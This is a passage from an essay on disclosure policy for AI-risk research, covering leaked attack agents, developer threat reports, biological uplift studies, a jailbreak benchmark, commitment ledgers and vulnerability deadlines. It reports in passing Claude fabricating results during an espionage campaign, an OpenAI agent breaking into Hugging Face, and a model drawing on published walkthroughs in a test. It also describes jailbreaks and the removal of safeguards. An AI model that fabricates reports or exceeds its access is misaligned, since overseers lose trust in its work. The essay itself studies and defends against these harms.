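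Withdrawing the tool Artex did not stop its spread. Its developer removed the code from GitHub on 8 October 2026, and an English translation appeared there the same day. Of 8,427 exposed installations that researchers counted between June and late November, 7,596 first appeared after the removal, according to The Hacker News' *ARTEX Was Taken Down But 7,596 New Consoles Showed Up Anyway* (2026). Many belonged to researchers and authorised testers, and some were counted twice because they moved between addresses. The removal may not have caused the growth, since official warnings were drawing attention to the tool during the same weeks.

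The Chinese company ThreatBook had a similar experience with CyberStrikeAI, which it bought in September 2026 and withdrew in November after attackers misused it. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that users had already made more than 1,300 copies on GitHub and that independent copies stayed online. The project's page had included an instruction to use the tool only on systems the user owned or had permission to test.

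In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, these tools extend the Goldilocks zone downwards, to less capable attackers. Italy's cybersecurity agency said that AI agents let attackers with little organisation achieve results that used to require skilled people. Anthropic expects the most dangerous attackers to differ from the rest in the code and tools they build around a model. Publishing that code saves attackers from having to build it themselves.

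Some of this would have happened anyway. Check Point's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) describes several criminal operations that ran for weeks on Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial programming tool. Autonomous attacks are also noisy, which may make them easier for defenders to detect. But John Hultquist of Google told Sabin that firms that help organisations after a break-in were at capacity and that some were turning clients away. Even if these tools eventually help defenders more than attackers, many defenders can't keep up now.

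This is good evidence against publishing a working attack agent on the assumption that defenders will gain more than attackers. It is much weaker evidence against publishing a written analysis, because a reader would still have to build the tool.

### Three hard cases

#### A software bug

The argument works well for a bug in ordinary software once the vendor has a patch, because attackers may well find the bug themselves and the patch removes it completely. The main doubt is whether users install the patch in time. Verizon's *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2025) found that owners fully fixed only about 54% of the flaws in edge devices, such as firewalls, during the year. Among breaches in which attackers exploited a software flaw, the share that involved edge devices or virtual private networks rose from 3% to 22% in a year.

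AI may also leave users less time to apply a fix. Attackers claimed in 2025 that a published tool called HexStrike AI had cut the time needed to exploit a flaw from several days to under ten minutes, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Exploit HexStrike AI to Breach New Vulnerabilities*. Some of them were selling access to vulnerable systems, so they had a reason to exaggerate. Still, faster attacks lower the share of defenders who apply a fix in time. In the worked example, a fall in that share from a half to a tenth was enough to reverse the result. Publishing details of a flaw is therefore easier to justify for a browser that updates itself than for a firewall whose owner has to install the fix.

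#### A weakness in an open-weight model

With an open-weight model, the benefit of publishing a weakness depends on who is harmed by it. Suppose a shop uses such a model to answer customers, and outsiders can trick it into revealing other people's orders. The shop wants a fix and will probably install one. But if the weakness lets the person running the model remove its safeguards, that person may be the attacker, with no reason to install a fix. The developer can strengthen only the next version, so publication prevents almost no harm from existing copies.

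The added harm may also be small, because people can already bypass or remove the safeguards on open-weight models, as Happe and colleagues note. A new method adds the most harm when a model had resisted the known methods. Publication can still help the developer decide whether to release its next model openly, but the developer could learn the same thing from a private report.

Defenders sometimes benefit from open-weight models. After an OpenAI agent broke into the AI company Hugging Face, safeguards kept Anthropic's Claude Opus from helping with the investigation, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead. This is a reason to release such models, but only a weak reason to publish new ways of removing their safeguards, since a model that was already available was enough for the investigation.

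#### A method of persuading people

The argument is usually weakest when the research describes a method of persuasion. For example, a study might find which AI-written messages are best at convincing pensioners to move their savings. A fraudster could use the result with little skill or equipment. Most pensioners would never read the study, and those who did might still fall for the messages. The defenders most likely to benefit from the details are banks, which can delay suspicious transfers, and online platforms, which can close accounts. Researchers can contact them privately.

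Going by the FBI's figures, AI still seems to play a small part in reported fraud. Scams using cloned voices of family members cost victims more than $5 million, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, in a year when total reported losses exceeded $20 billion. The true figure is probably higher, since victims may not realise that a voice was synthetic. Families can protect themselves fairly well by hanging up and ringing the relative back. For that, they need to know that such calls happen, but not which script works best, so the benefit to defenders justifies a public warning much more easily than it justifies publishing the tested method.

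## The argument that the public and governments need the evidence

Outsiders learn of many AI risks only if a developer tells them. A spy who plans an intrusion with a chatbot leaves a record on the developer's servers, where no journalist or minister can read it. Developers who publish what they find in such records argue that people can't prepare for, regulate or object to a danger they don't know about.

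Researchers outside the developers can also produce evidence of what models can do. In 2025, researchers at New York University used a publicly available version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. Outsiders can sometimes detect real misuse too. The Stack reports that the security firm Volexity concluded with high confidence that a hacking group was using language models, partly because some of the group's decisions made no sense.

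Developers have a detailed record of how people use their models. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that this lets AI companies see threats that even governments can't. Governments and United Nations panels used to piece together information about foreign weapons programmes from recovered hardware and public sources, whereas Anthropic found several programmes by investigating its own users. One scientist in a state research programme asked Claude to keep the descriptions of toxins in his progress reports vague, an instruction that Anthropic could see but the reports' readers presumably could not.

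This record has a large gap, because developers can't observe people who run open-weight models on their own computers. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described influence operations that relied on such models, so the companies' reports probably miss much of that activity.

### Warning, accountability and checking

The argument combines three claims that require different amounts of detail. The simplest is that people need a warning so they can prepare. The warning can be short, but it must reach people who can act on it.

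The democratic accountability argument is that voters and legislators can't challenge a company's decisions without knowing the results of those decisions. This kind of accountability requires a company to publish its own failures, even though a warning might be useful without them.

Scientific checking requires the most detail, because other researchers need enough of the data and method to find out whether a result is true. But details that let them repeat a dangerous test may also help someone cause the harm being studied.

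### Anthropic's espionage report

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, while Claude did an estimated 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes made them up, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

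Anthropic wrote that it was publishing the case to help industry, government and researchers strengthen their defences. It expected the techniques to spread. It had already banned the accounts and shared information privately with the authorities, industry partners and some affected organisations.

The public report did not name the victims or the attackers' tools. It also contained no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that let an organisation check whether the same attackers have been in its network. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained on LinkedIn that "there's nothing in the report" that defenders could act on. A security specialist known as djnn made much the same complaint and added that outsiders could verify very little of the report.

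Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied through CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it. He said it was "not something that we wanted to share with the general public". The article gives no reason, but one may be that attackers would learn from a published address that somebody had found it.

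Private sharing can miss some victims. Anthropic could contact organisations that the group had attacked through Claude, but not those it had attacked by other means. A chemical manufacturer in that position that had no agreement with Anthropic would have needed public indicators to look for the intruders.

Leaving out the tool names is harder to justify. Anthropic wrote that most of the tools were open source, and Beaumont said that defenders could already detect the techniques. If both are right, attackers would have learned almost nothing new from the names.

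Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up, how often people had intervened and where the model had failed. She suggested publishing prompts and code samples, which might also have helped attackers. But Anthropic could have answered some of her questions with little risk. Klein told CyberScoop that people had built the software around Claude, which was the hardest part, and that without AI the campaign would have taken a team of about ten. Including these facts in the report would have made its claims about autonomy easier to judge.

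The warning also reached the public with errors. Anthropic's public summary first said that the attack had involved thousands of requests per second. A day later, Anthropic corrected this to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. CyberScoop's article opened by reporting a claim that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, but Anthropic had written that they targeted about 30 and failed to breach most of them.

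SC Media pointed out that full verification often takes time, since victims must finish their own investigations and governments must coordinate before naming an attacker. Later events have supported the warning. By September 2026, Anthropic had seen the same way of operating among every class of attacker it investigated. *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a case from Google in which attackers used an AI coding chatbot to go from one compromised cloud system to a mass theft of passwords in under six hours. The FBI's warning about Artex also supports the earlier warning. None of this confirms who was behind the 2025 campaign, or that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work.

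### Later threat reports

The three companies describe their aims differently. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026) is meant to "arm defenders" and is written mainly for security professionals. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) is also written for civil society and the public. Anthropic's September report comes closest to arguing from accountability, because the company says it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use of its services.

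The publications differ more in how much technical detail they give than in their aims. Google's May edition lists techniques by their codes in ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods, and in a similar catalogue for AI.

| Report | Detail available to readers | Restricted or left out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, November 2025 | The stages of the attack and the division of work between people and AI | Indicators, tool names and victims |
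| Google Threat Intelligence Group, February 2026 | Names of groups and malware, with some sample prompts | Indicators, which are free but require registration |
| Google Threat Intelligence Group, May 2026 | Names of malware, and techniques by catalogue code | The product with an unknown flaw, which Google helped its maker address |
| OpenAI, June 2026 | Hashtags and screenshots of posts | The names of the company and people behind the accounts |
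| Anthropic, September 2026 | Names of malware and, for a network of fake dating apps, its web domains | Some indicators, which went directly to Apple and Google |

Anthropic published more information for defenders in 2026 than it had in the espionage report. Outsiders could also compare this information with other evidence, such as Microsoft's earlier report on a method that one Russian group used to steal data from hotel guests.

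OpenAI's reports are easier to check because influence operations happen in public. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case from February in which the user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi. The model refused, but the user later returned with a status report suggesting the campaign had gone ahead anyway. OpenAI searched the web for a hashtag mentioned in the status report and found a small number of matching posts. The most-viewed image on one art site had 108 views. OpenAI also explained which of the user's claims it could not confirm. Anyone could repeat the search, but they would still have to trust OpenAI about the conversations.

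When a campaign has reached almost nobody, publicity can give it an audience. The June report covers two Chinese campaigns, one of which blamed data centres for higher electricity bills in the United States. Because OpenAI found little engagement with either, many people who heard of them probably did so through the company. OpenAI also had an interest in the subject, since it depends on data centres and accounts connected to the other campaign had falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. It acknowledged that the debate about electricity prices was legitimate, but readers may still become more suspicious of honest critics.

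Accountability requires companies to report their own failures, and Anthropic has reported some. Its safeguards blocked many but not all requests from a group in Yemen developing guided weapons. Claude also stayed in character for a fake dating network in effectively all the exchanges Anthropic sampled. The network's AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people in two weeks.

But Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they do not show how common misuse is. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) uses a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity over one year, and classifies real attacks using ATT&CK. Verizon included some of the results in its annual report on data breaches. The study is better evidence about patterns of misuse, although it can't cover accounts that Anthropic failed to catch.

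### Biological risk studies

Developers also run experiments to estimate what a model would let people do. OpenAI published an early example, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*, in January 2024. The company recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to answer questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. Half of each group had access to GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half had only the internet.

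GPT-4 raised the biologists' average accuracy score by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale and the students' by 0.25. OpenAI described this as at most a mild uplift, and the differences were not statistically significant. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that OpenAI's statistical correction for making many comparisons had hidden a worrying result. He could make that argument because OpenAI had published its statistics, which let readers do some scientific checking without seeing the answers.

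The result is weak evidence about current models. In 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 reported a small trial in which people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, compared with 63% for those who also had the model without its safeguards. Anthropic now says that its 2025 models were clearly well below the level needed to help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't give the same assurance about its current models.

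System cards in 2026, including the one for Mythos Preview, still report such tests mainly as scores and general descriptions. Developers withhold the questions and marked answers because a set of correct answers about biological weapons would be seriously dangerous to release. Readers can therefore see that a model scored well but can't judge whether the test was hard. The scores are enough for a warning, but they give other scientists little to check.

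Even a perfect test can't show that anyone would use a model in this way. Anthropic tried to provide evidence of such use in its September report, which describes five cases of scientists whose work could support biological weapons. The company believes no other private firm had published such evidence. It says it withheld the countries, institutions, "specific biological agents" and research techniques, although the report names chikungunya virus and describes work on bird flu. The company presumably meant that it withheld the particular strains and experimental details.

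Anthropic does not claim that these scientists intended harm, and it withheld their identities partly because exposure could endanger them. This also limits accountability. In one case the work was intended for a military institute, but the country's citizens can't ask their government about it because they don't know which country it is.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Anthropic had claimed much less. It found roughly 35 research efforts in a 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, and described most of them as ordinary civilian science. It also said the cases were not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

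The report may be most useful in the debate about who should have access to advanced biological models. In two cases, Anthropic's automated filter let most of the work on toxins through by design, because it could not distinguish medical research from weapons research. Anthropic concludes that companies need to vet the users of such models. Outsiders can assess that reasoning without seeing the underlying conversations, but they have to trust Anthropic's account of the facts.

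### Ethical analyses

Studies of ethical and social risks rarely contain anything an attacker could copy. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind, describes 21 risks in six areas, including discrimination, misinformation and environmental damage. It says that language models could produce false stories cheaply, which propagandists had probably already guessed, but it gives no method for doing so.

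*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), by Iason Gabriel and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, covers assistants that plan and act on a user's behalf. Its topics include when such an assistant manipulates its user and what happens when people come to depend on one emotionally. They published it before such assistants were in wide use, when companies could still change the designs easily. Warnings this early are the most useful, but they are also the hardest to support with evidence.

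For *Generative AI Misuse* (2024), also from Google DeepMind, Nahema Marchal and colleagues collected about 200 cases of misuse that the media had reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Most needed little technical skill, and impersonating people was among the most common tactics. Since the cases were already public, the study gave attackers little beyond a ready-made collection. It also shows how much the media miss. Reporters can find a fake video of a politician, but they would be unlikely to find a case like one in Anthropic's September report, in which a procurement manager in Moscow used a chatbot to get around export controls.

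Publishing such work mostly risks drawing attention to harms, damaging the publisher's reputation and exposing it to liability. A list of harms may point a malicious reader towards one he had overlooked, though a list of 21 gives him little idea which would be worth his time. The risk to the publisher is often greater. Journalists can quote a company's own researchers on how its products might discriminate, and a person who sues over such harm can cite the study to show that the company foresaw it. Bostrom's typology includes an "embarrassment hazard" for the harm that people or organisations suffer when awkward facts come out.

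A company may want to stay quiet to avoid embarrassment or a lawsuit, but that is no reason for the public to want silence. Fear of either may make the company fix the problem. The exception is that companies may stop commissioning honest studies if every one becomes evidence against its publisher, and nobody would then be warned.

### Whether a confidential briefing would be enough

A developer could give all this evidence to a government in private, which would keep it from most attackers. This is often better when only a few people can act on a warning. When Google Threat Intelligence Group found criminals preparing to use an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool, the public could not have repaired the flaw. The group worked with the tool's maker and did not name the product in its report.

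A briefing works less well when the people at risk are numerous or live in several countries. The Russian group in Anthropic's September report targeted organisations in Ukraine, elsewhere in Europe, and in North Africa and Asia. Officials in Washington might have passed a warning to all of them, or might have kept it secret to protect their own investigations.

Developers can also brief governments before they publish. Anthropic told governments and other AI companies about the chikungunya case in May 2026, four months before it told the public. The operator of the service the scientists were using regained access within days, so private action did not end the problem. Publication let people outside government discuss whether companies should vet their users, though it probably would not have ended the problem either.

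A confidential briefing is a poor substitute for publication when the aim is accountability. The government may want the company to succeed or may use the same models itself, and voters can't tell whether officials responded well to a warning the public never heard about. A regulator with the power to demand records could still learn more than any reader of a voluntary report, since the company would no longer choose the cases. The public would then need to know at least what the regulator looked for and what it concluded.

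Private access may be the best way to check dangerous research. Independent biologists could examine the questions and answers behind a system card and publish their verdict without releasing the material. But someone has to choose those biologists and protect what they see, and no agency was willing to take on a similar job in the bird flu dispute.

The case for confidentiality is weakest for ethical analyses. For example, a private warning to a minister that people may become dependent on AI companions contains little that would be dangerous to publish, and keeping it secret mainly protects the company that sells the companions.

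## How much detail to publish

A publisher who decides that people need a warning still has to decide how much detail to include. Authors who want neither full publication nor silence can cut a few details, show them only to selected people, or prove that a document exists without letting anyone read it. Most of the publications discussed so far made some compromise like this. For example, Collaborations Pharmaceuticals published its experiment without its list of molecules, and Liu and colleagues withheld their templates.

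### The disclosure ladder

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, arranges the options into a "disclosure ladder" with four levels.

| Level | What the authors release | Who can check the sensitive part |
|---|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, data where the law allows, the test procedure and overall results | Anyone |
| L1, public with redactions | The same, without dangerous prompts, model weights or attack details, and with a recorded reason | Nobody outside, unless the authors also grant access |
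| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, to vetted outsiders who accept conditions | The vetted outsiders |
| L3, delayed release | A notice that the material exists and why it is secret, then the material once the risk has fallen or defences exist | Nobody outside at first, then anyone |

The options on the ladder restrict different things, so they don't form a single scale from open to closed. Redaction limits what is published, controlled access limits who can read it, and delay determines when. Whittlestone and Ovadya separated these choices in 2019. Authors can combine them, for instance by giving material to vetted researchers now and to everyone in a year.

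Navaie's ladder relies on a distinction between showing readers the evidence for a claim and giving them the capability the claim is about. Drug companies publish their trial plans and data on side effects but not how to make the drug. An AI developer could likewise publish how it ran a test and how often the model failed, without the prompts that made it fail.

The distinction works for drugs because a reader can judge a trial without the recipe, but it works less well when the dangerous material is itself the evidence. A working exploit is the best proof that a software flaw is real, and the withheld questions in biological weapons tests raise the same problem. Authors who withhold such material have to offer weaker evidence, such as a score or an outside expert's verdict.

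Navaie thinks authors who withhold something should list what they withheld, justify it, explain how qualified people can get access, and say when they will reconsider. This takes little effort and would have improved some earlier publications. If Anthropic's espionage report had listed its indicators of compromise as withheld, defenders would have known that they existed and whom to ask. Ekins gave a reason for keeping his list of molecules secret, but he didn't say how anyone could get access or when he would reconsider. He may still have been right to refuse, because every extra copy of such a list increases the chance of a leak.

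A list of omissions can also create an attention hazard, because attackers can learn from it what to look for. Navaie's public log would therefore name only the categories of withheld material. The ladder also covers trade secrets, and so do some laws that let developers redact documents they must publish. Readers need to know which kind of secret an omission protects, because otherwise a company could present a commercial secret as a dangerous one.

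The ladder is still only a proposal. Navaie tested whether readers could consistently score eight existing papers against the wider code of practice that includes the ladder. This does not show that using the ladder makes publication safer.

### What MLCommons released and withheld

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce something it would normally refuse. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) measured how well eight open-weight models resist known jailbreaks. MLCommons, which develops shared tests for AI systems, released the results in October. Across the models, the share of unsafe responses rose from about 11% for ordinary harmful requests to about 19% when the testers added jailbreaks.

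Maple and colleagues think a public report on jailbreaks may include aggregate results, broad categories of attack, scoring methods and sanitised examples. It should leave out exact prompts, reusable templates and code. They would decide how much to release partly by four properties of the weakness:

- **Severity:** how much harm it could do.
- **Transferability:** whether it also affects other models.
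- **Scalability:** whether attackers could exploit it on a large scale.
- **Patchability:** whether anyone can fix it.

They give no weights, so two careful people could apply these factors to the same weakness and disagree. Transferability is a reason for both secrecy and disclosure, because a jailbreak that works on many models is more useful to attackers but also one that more developers need to hear about. Maple and colleagues therefore tell developers in general terms how the safeguard fails, but keep the prompts secret. In their own study, patchability favours secrecy because nobody can patch every copy of an open-weight model.

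The jailbreaks came from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, so attackers could find them too. Keeping the selection secret mainly denies attackers a tested shortlist.

MLCommons published an overall grade for each model, but it averaged the results for each area of harm and each category of attack across all eight models. Readers therefore can't look up which model is easiest to get answers about weapons from, which would help an attacker. But the main reason Maple and colleagues give for withholding each model's breakdown is accuracy. They had only 24 starting prompts for each area of harm, and their automated judge still made too many errors. They plan to publish more once they can include proper margins of error.

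They will make an exception for weapons capable of mass harm, where they expect never to publish anything more detailed than the average, because the worst outcome would be catastrophic and a lack of specialised knowledge holds most attackers back. They examined child sexual exploitation just as closely, but expect to publish separate results for each model in future because child-safety experts told them this would help organisations responding to such abuse. This approach seems sensible because it depends on who would use a particular table, not just on how alarming the subject is.

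The omissions make one result hard to interpret. Three of the five larger models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than without it. These models may be robust, may not have understood the altered prompts, or may have refused because the prompts looked like jailbreaks. The automated judge may also have made mistakes. Someone with the prompts and responses could probably find out why. MLCommons keeps this evidence for authorised auditors and researchers, but the only review it reports so far is a member organisation's review of the attack code.

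### Tiered access to the DNA screening study

MLCommons gives few details about how an outsider would get access. A study of DNA screening published in *Science* in October 2025 has a much more developed system for granting access.

Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for anything dangerous. In 2023, Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington used AI to design alternative genetic codes for the toxin ricin. They sent the sequences to four DNA companies, and virtually all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at MIT. This shows a gap in screening, but the researchers worked on computers and did not show that the redesigned toxins would work.

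Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, told the researchers at the workshop that they probably did not want to distribute the paper. Before publishing, the researchers worked confidentially with DNA companies and others on better screening. Horvitz writes in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that companies around the world have adopted the improvements.

Horvitz and his colleagues consulted government agencies, biosecurity organisations and policy experts about how much to publish. Some wanted full transparency so that other scientists could reproduce the work and build on it, while others wanted restraint. The researchers chose tiered access, with a summary published for everyone and sensitive data given only to vetted applicants.

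The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation, holds the restricted material. It sorts the data and code into several tiers by how dangerous they are. Researchers requesting access give their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to disclose the material. IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the system permanently.

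*Science*'s leadership accepted this arrangement. Horvitz believes it was the first time a leading scientific journal had formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The journal and the researchers both decided to withhold information, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

During the bird flu dispute, which also involved *Science*, no agency would do what IBBIS now does. If that was why the US biosecurity board gave up on partial publication, IBBIS's role is a real advance.

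IBBIS is not neutral, though. Its technical lead, Tessa Alexanian, co-authored the study, according to a Microsoft podcast about the work, and Microsoft pays for the access system. A scientist who suspects the result is wrong has to apply to an organisation that helped produce it. Even if the application succeeds, the non-disclosure agreement may stop the scientist from showing the public exactly where the error is. None of this suggests that IBBIS would turn a critic away, but a custodian with no part in the study would be more reassuring.

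The restrictions may also last a long time. Microsoft's *Strengthening biosecurity in the era of AI* (June 2026) described most DNA screening as still voluntary and uneven, so the details could remain useful to an attacker who finds a company that doesn't use the improved screening.

### Test questions that models could learn

Maple and colleagues give another reason for secrecy, unrelated to criminals. Published test questions can end up in the material developers use to train their models, and a model can then score well because it has learned the test. Developers can also train a model to score well with an automated judge if they can study that judge. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks stay useful for almost no time.

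Anthropic ran into a version of this problem when it tested Mythos Preview. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked the model to exploit known flaws in Linux, and in a few cases it referred to published walkthroughs. The researchers turned to undiscovered flaws, which the model could not have memorised.

Withholding test questions can make sense even when they are harmless. A test of whether chatbots give tenants sound legal advice contains nothing dangerous, but its results mean little if developers have trained their models on the answers. Because the aim is to keep the questions from developers, this reason for secrecy holds even if attackers already have the information. It is strongest for independent testers, since a company that writes the test for its own model already has the questions. In that case, keeping them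 off the web only prevents the company from training on them by accident.

Testers can publish part of a test to show what it is like. AILuminate, the safety benchmark on which MLCommons based its jailbreak test, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private official one. Other testers regularly generate new prompts. Testers usually have little reason to keep a retired test's questions secret, unless the questions are dangerous in themselves.

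Undiscovered software flaws make good test questions for AI models, but they are among the most dangerous to publish. When Anthropic reported on Mythos Preview in April 2026, the owners of the affected software had fully fixed fewer than 1% of the potential flaws the model had found. Carlini and colleagues left out details and admitted that this made some of their claims hard to verify.

### Cryptographic commitments

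Their partial solution was a cryptographic commitment, a published fingerprint of a secret document. It works as follows:

1. The researcher describes the flaw in a document, or saves the program that exploits it.
2. A mathematical procedure called a hash function turns the file into a short string of characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing one comma gives a completely different string.
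3. The researcher publishes the string and keeps the file secret.
4. Once it is safe, the researcher publishes the file.
5. Anyone can put the file through the same function. If the result matches the published string, the researcher had that exact file when the string appeared.

Anthropic used SHA-3, a standard family of hash functions. No one knows a practical way to recover a file from its SHA-3 string, which keeps the flaw secret, or to find two different files with the same string, which stops the researcher from swapping in a more impressive file later.

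The file must also be hard to guess. If it contained only the name of the faulty product, an attacker could run a thousand product names through the function and see which one matched. A detailed technical report contains far too much information to guess this way.

A commitment proves only that somebody had a file, and Carlini and colleagues point out in a footnote that their files "could be empty". Even a genuine report might describe a trivial flaw, or one that somebody else had already found. Until the researcher publishes the file, readers are mostly relying on a promise that the researcher would be embarrassed to break.

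The April report contained 15 of these strings, covering attacks on web browsers, a way past a phone's lock screen and flaws in cryptography libraries, among other things. Anthropic promised to publish the file behind each string within 135 days of reporting the flaw to whoever could fix it. By mid-July, about 14 weeks after the report came out, it had published none of the 15 files. That was still within the deadline for any flaw it had reported around when the report came out.

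Anthropic has since moved to a much larger public ledger of commitments, which had 7,349 entries on 2 November 2026. By then, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws to the software's maintainers and knew of fixes for 629. The ledger does not show what happened to the April commitments, because it uses a longer version of SHA-3 and nobody can match its strings directly with the earlier ones. It now describes a flaw in the virtual machine software Firecracker that resembles one the April report discussed without naming the product, but only the file behind the April string could confirm that they are the same.

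Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the ledger shows details of each flaw in stages. At first it shows only the string and a date. After Anthropic reports the flaw, the ledger also shows its estimated severity, and when the disclosure period ends, the software's name. Readers can then usually download the committed file and check it themselves.

The dates are less reliable than the strings. Anthropic takes the date of each commitment from its own records, and that date may be earlier than the day the string first appeared in public. Outsiders can confirm only the date it appeared in public, and only if someone kept a copy of the page.

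Commitments also allow selective opening. A company could commit to a thousand files, open the hundred that turned out well and never mention the rest. Anthropic guards against this by never removing a string and by marking the findings it withdraws, so anyone can count them.

In June, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, noted that ten findings had passed Anthropic's 90-day limit without being opened, although Anthropic's policy allows extensions (Garrity, 2026, *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*). About five months after Anthropic announced the Glasswing project, he counted 245 withdrawn entries and 202 fixed ones, which made him doubt Anthropic's figure for how many findings were real (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

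The withdrawals are weaker evidence than they look, because Anthropic also withdraws an entry when it edits the file, which then needs a new string. But the number of commitments is clearly a poor measure of the number of discoveries. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals, mainly because many of the reported findings duplicated each other.

### What omissions cost

Omitting details makes a claim harder to check, but publishing everything does not guarantee that anyone will check it. In a pilot study, Navaie looked for signs of independent verification in ten papers on AI alignment and found none. With a sample this small, the true share showing such signs could be as high as about 28%, and only one person assessed the papers. Even so, withholding details probably hinders checking less than it would in a field where scientists routinely repeated each other's work.

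Being able to check a claim still matters, because people tend to try when the claim is surprising or a great deal depends on it. Controlled access preserves that ability only if somebody uses the access. A publisher can also have a reviewer with no stake in the result examine the material before publication.

In April, Anthropic could not show readers most of the flaws Mythos Preview had found, but it reported that outside experts had reviewed 198 of them and agreed exactly with Claude's severity ratings in 89% of cases. Anthropic was paying these experts, but they had at least seen the evidence. Based on their reviews, Carlini and colleagues suggested that Mythos Preview had probably found over a thousand more critical flaws.

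Once the ledger included more details, Garrity could compare Claude's ratings with the software maintainers' ratings. Of the flaws both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the two most serious categories, while the maintainers put only 51.3% there. Anthropic says that maintainers often apply project-specific rules that Claude can't see, so part of the gap may reflect different standards. Readers could not make this comparison in April, and Anthropic could not have given them the details they needed without exposing software that nobody had fixed.

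## When to publish and how long to wait for a fix

Under coordinated disclosure, the details of a software flaw stay secret until the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes. The deadline is hard to choose because users are at risk if the details come out before a fix, but also if attackers find the flaw during the wait.

### How Anthropic reports a flaw

Anthropic uses Claude to search open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets out its rules, with new time limits for flaws it reports from 1 January 2027. For earlier reports, the process works roughly like this:

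1. Claude finds a candidate flaw.
2. One of six outside security firms tries to reproduce it and judges how serious it is. This is called triage.
3. If the flaw is real, the reviewers check whether a fix already exists and write a report.
4. The software's maintainers receive the report privately, with a suggested patch where possible. The 90-day deadline starts.
5. If the maintainers don't reply within 30 days, Anthropic aims to bring in an outside coordinator.
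6. If they release a patch, Anthropic generally waits another 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install it.
7. If there is no patch after 90 days, Anthropic publishes anyway, though it may allow 14 more days to maintainers who are making progress.

A patch on day 80 would put full publication at about day 125. If attackers are already using a flaw, Anthropic aims to disclose it within seven days.

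Garrity complained that the policy contradicts itself, because it calls for releasing details once a patch is out and also for waiting 45 days after the patch. The wait probably applies only to full technical details, but the policy doesn't specify what the earlier details include.

By November 2026, Anthropic had sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports directly to maintainers without the outside review, and it warns that these may include false positives. In May it said that maintainers had asked for the unvetted reports, but by November it described such requests as only one of the reasons for sending them.

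### What justifies a deadline

Schneier argued that vendors would have little reason to hurry if finders waited until the fix was ready, and the estimate from Arora's group supports him. Secrecy also doesn't protect users from an attacker who finds the flaw independently, and users can't take precautions against a flaw they have never heard of.

The threat of publication works only if vendors believe it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, publishes on a set day whether or not the vendor has a fix. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* records five exceptions in 12 years.

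Anthropic has been more lenient. In November it had still not published reports of some high- and critical-severity flaws that had passed its own deadline, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. It did not say how many flaws were involved. Zorz (2026), in *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, pointed out that the deadline these flaws had passed was already three times as long as the one Anthropic was about to adopt for serious flaws.

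There is a decent case for giving volunteers more time. A large company that misses a deadline can usually put more engineers on the problem, whereas someone who maintains a library in the evenings may have no more time to give. *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic's May 2026 update, reports that some maintainers asked the company to slow down because they needed longer to design patches. A suggested patch probably helps them more than a deadline does. But their users are still exposed while they work, so this is a reason for extensions with an end date.

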